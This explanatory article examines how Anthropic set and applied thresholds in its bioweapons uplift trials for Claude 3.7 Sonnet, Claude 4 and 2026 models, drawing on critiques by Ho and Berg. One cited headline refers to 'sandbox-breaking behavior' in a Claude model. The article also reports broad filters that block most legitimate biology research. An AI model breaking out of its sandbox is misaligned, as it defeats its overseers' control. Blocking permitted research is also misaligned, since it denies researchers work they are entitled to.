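Anthropic says it "pre-registered" the 80 percent limit, meaning that it fixed the number before it saw the results. The ratio gave the more reassuring answer, but Anthropic attributes the ratio's limits to "further threat analysis" without saying when it did that analysis. The timing matters because a company that already knows its results can choose a limit that its model will pass. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, and it used the same ratios again for its next models.

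The two sets of limits also fit together badly, as a calculation from the control groups' scores shows.

| | Sepal (control group 24%) | Anthropic employees (control group 27%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score that gives a ratio of 2.8 | 67% | 76% |
| Ratio at an average score of 80% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Average score that gives a ratio of 5 | 120% | 135% |

A model that raised the average score to 80 percent would have had ASL-3 capabilities by one standard, but by the other it would have been only slightly above the acceptable level. Ho and Berg pointed out that no model could reach the fivefold limit if scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

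In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the fivefold limit, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it means the gain divided by the model-assisted score. A fivefold improvement then gives exactly 0.8, so the two limits would be equivalent and equally impossible to reach. If raw uplift is instead the difference between the two scores, and the control group scores 25 percent, the model-assisted group would have to score 105 percent to reach the limit.

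The objection is weaker against the lower limit, which a model could exceed and which Anthropic used to rule out ASL-3. But it is still a reason to think that Anthropic took limits designed for something else and applied them to rubric scores.

### Real-world limits for a written task

A fivefold limit makes more sense for the probability that an attack succeeds. If 1% of groups would succeed without a model, a fivefold increase would bring that to 5%, still far below the maximum of 100%. Anthropic says it estimates success rates for whole projects with and without a model, but it hasn't published how it arrived at 5 or 2.8.

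Anthropic says it used a similar limit for the written trials to be conservative. The reasoning seems to be that written trials leave out obstacles that a model is less able to help with, such as manual skill and access to materials. Uplift should therefore be larger in the trials than in the real world, so a model that stays below 2.8 in the trials should be even further below it in practice.

That is plausible as far as the missing obstacles are concerned, but marks and success rates don't necessarily rise by the same factor. In the earlier example of a ten-step project, raising each step's reliability from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the average mark by only 1.1, but the chance of overall success by 2.6. A ratio of 2.1 in marks could therefore go with a much larger ratio in success rates, or with no change at all if there is one essential step that nobody gets right. This is why the critical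 failures were more informative than the ratio.

The RSP gives none of these numbers and describes the capability threshold only in words. An outsider reading the policy couldn't have known which result would trigger ASL-3, and Anthropic could change the limits between models without changing the policy. Anthropic's description of the Claude 4 trial omits the limits of 50 and 80 percent for the average score.

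This flexibility has some merit, because a ratio written into the policy would have changed its meaning within months, when Deloitte updated the rubric. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by publishing the limits for each test before running it. Its competitors disclosed even less. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't specify clear risk thresholds for any of their individual biological tests.

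### The other biological tests

The uplift trials were one of several tests, and the others gave mixed results too.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning by Deloitte's experts | No fixed limit | ASL-3 not warranted |
| Long virology task | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 69.7% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
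| Virology questions with images | Expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline |

Anthropic developed the long virology task with Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Claude worked through its 13 subtasks by itself, using software tools, and scored 69.7 percent. This was closer to the rule-in limit than to the rule-out limit, and Anthropic conceded that the test alone could not rule out ASL-3.

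The results on the knowledge questions were more reassuring. Specialists with doctorates had answered the same 33 questions in 2024, and to reach the threshold Claude had to match or beat them on more than 80 percent, or at least 27. It did so on 17. Anthropic later gave the score as 18 and described the human grading as unreliable, but these problems seem unlikely to account for such a wide gap.

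Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor both passed the human baseline on the virology questions with images. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the baseline because human experts did well only within their own specialties, and Anthropic wanted to know whether a model was good at all of them. It didn't report whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet met that standard. Three months later, it used a lower limit, the experts' average score of 22.1 percent, and called the test saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded it. Ho and Berg thought the test probably wasn't saturated, since the best score by any model was 43.8 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement.

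They also pointed out that a model that does badly on tests like these probably can't help an attacker much, but one that does well may or may not be able to. By early 2025 Claude was no longer doing badly, so the tests provided much less evidence that it was safe.

Deloitte's experts concluded that releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk. Some emphasized that Claude caused too many critical failures for a whole project to succeed, while others emphasized notable improvements in particular areas.

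Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps, made fewer mistakes in critical ones and could help a user for longer. But in its published reasoning, it concluded that the total uplift was still limited, because no participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

### The review and the decision

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and the Alignment Stress Testing team independently criticised that report. Normally there is one round of this, but the early results were complicated enough that the teams went through several, revising their analyses and challenging each other's assumptions.

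Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed. TIME reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the release by 10 days. In its own account of the review, Anthropic mentions the additional rounds but no delay.

Having a second team look for flaws guards against careless analysis, but it doesn't remove the incentive problem Ho and Berg described, because both teams and both decision-makers worked for the company that wanted to sell the model. Ho and Berg would put more trust in tests by outside bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute or RAND, but noted that these bodies often don't get access to new models before release. Anthropic published some inconvenient results, including the 69.7 percent figure and a warning about its next model, which is some evidence against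 the suspicion that it was hiding a danger.

### "Sufficiently far away", but perhaps not for long

Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 capability thresholds, so ASL-2 safeguards remained appropriate. It also saw a "substantial probability" that the next model would require ASL-3 safeguards, and said it would speed up work on safety classifiers and monitoring in the meantime.

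These statements are compatible if "sufficiently far" refers to the time until the next full round of tests, since a model can be safely below a threshold while progress is fast enough for the next one to reach it. The prediction was also weaker than it may sound, because the next model would need ASL-3 safeguards even if Anthropic merely couldn't rule out that it had reached the threshold.

The numerical limits alone wouldn't have justified the judgement "sufficiently far away". With groups of about nine people, most of the plausible ranges for the uplift ratio extended past 2.8. The long virology task hadn't ruled out ASL-3, and people could still find ways to get more out of the same model after its release. The judgement therefore rested heavily on the critical failures. It was defensible, especially as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) had performed about as well in the trial and was already in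 public use.

Mowshowitz accepted the release decision in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*. He thought Anthropic was trying much harder than other companies and called its safety work "world-class". He described the uplift result as below the threshold, but "not by all that much", and expected models to enter dangerous territory soon. He also quoted Luca Righetti, who noted that OpenAI had given a similar warning about its own next models.

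### The prediction comes true

Anthropic released its next models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. It had repeated the trial with people from two contractors, Sepal and Mercor, who had up to two days to write their plans. Those with Claude could also use its Research tool. The figures in the last column of the table come from the same rough method as the ranges for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that each group had nine people and that ± means a standard deviation.

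| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio | Illustrative 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 1.7 to 3.6 |

Every participant's plan again contained critical failures. Claude Opus 4's results were also below 2.8, the level at which Anthropic had said the risk would be acceptable, and below the old limit of 80 percent for the average score. Yet Anthropic considered them too close to rule out ASL-3. In practice, it wanted some margin below 2.8 but never said how much.

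A margin is sensible with groups this small, since the range for Claude Opus 4 goes well past the limit of 2.8, though the range for Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't. The change in rubric is another reason for a margin. Under the updated rubric, Claude Opus 4's ratio was about 1.65 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that proportion had held under the original rubric, Claude Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 and exceeded the limit. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it would have held, but a limit that stays the same while the rubric changes is hard to interpret.

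Other tests supported the same conclusion. Given five attempts, Claude Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one long virology task, above the rule-in limit, and 72 percent on another. Deloitte's experts saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and several outside testers said the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested. But Claude Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of the 33 knowledge questions, no more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had.

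Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. When it announced the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic stressed that it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them. It called them a precaution that would let it develop and refine the protections before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. This description makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was, because the RSP required ASL-3 safeguards as long as Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for them.

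The new safeguards included classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous CBRN content. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop people from getting help with long projects, not to block every dangerous fact. It also reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the model's weights.

Ho and Berg criticized the tests but thought Anthropic was largely justified. They didn't see strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they couldn't rule it out either.

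### How Anthropic judges the risk in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can effectively replace expert talent, the scarce resource for such weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for new weapons among that year's changes to the policy.

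Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it lacked CB-2 capabilities. Later that month, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which it said hadn't overcome several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

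The question the 2025 trials were meant to answer has thus become less important for new releases. Anthropic treats even its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and applies matching safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it ran only automated tests on this model, without human experts or participants, because the model was less capable than its leading models. Skipping an uplift trial is much less risky when the model gets the stricter safeguards anyway.

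Anthropic restricts more than weapons-related requests on its most capable models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the generally available version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions. Such broad filters hinder legitimate researchers. Anthropic said that the new version blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than the previous one in early testing.

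Anthropic now tests experts instead of novices. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes two scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

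These are estimates of time saved, and the quoted passages don't include control-group results, so the estimates can't be compared with the 2.1-fold figure. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear how high the numbers would have to be for it to decide otherwise.
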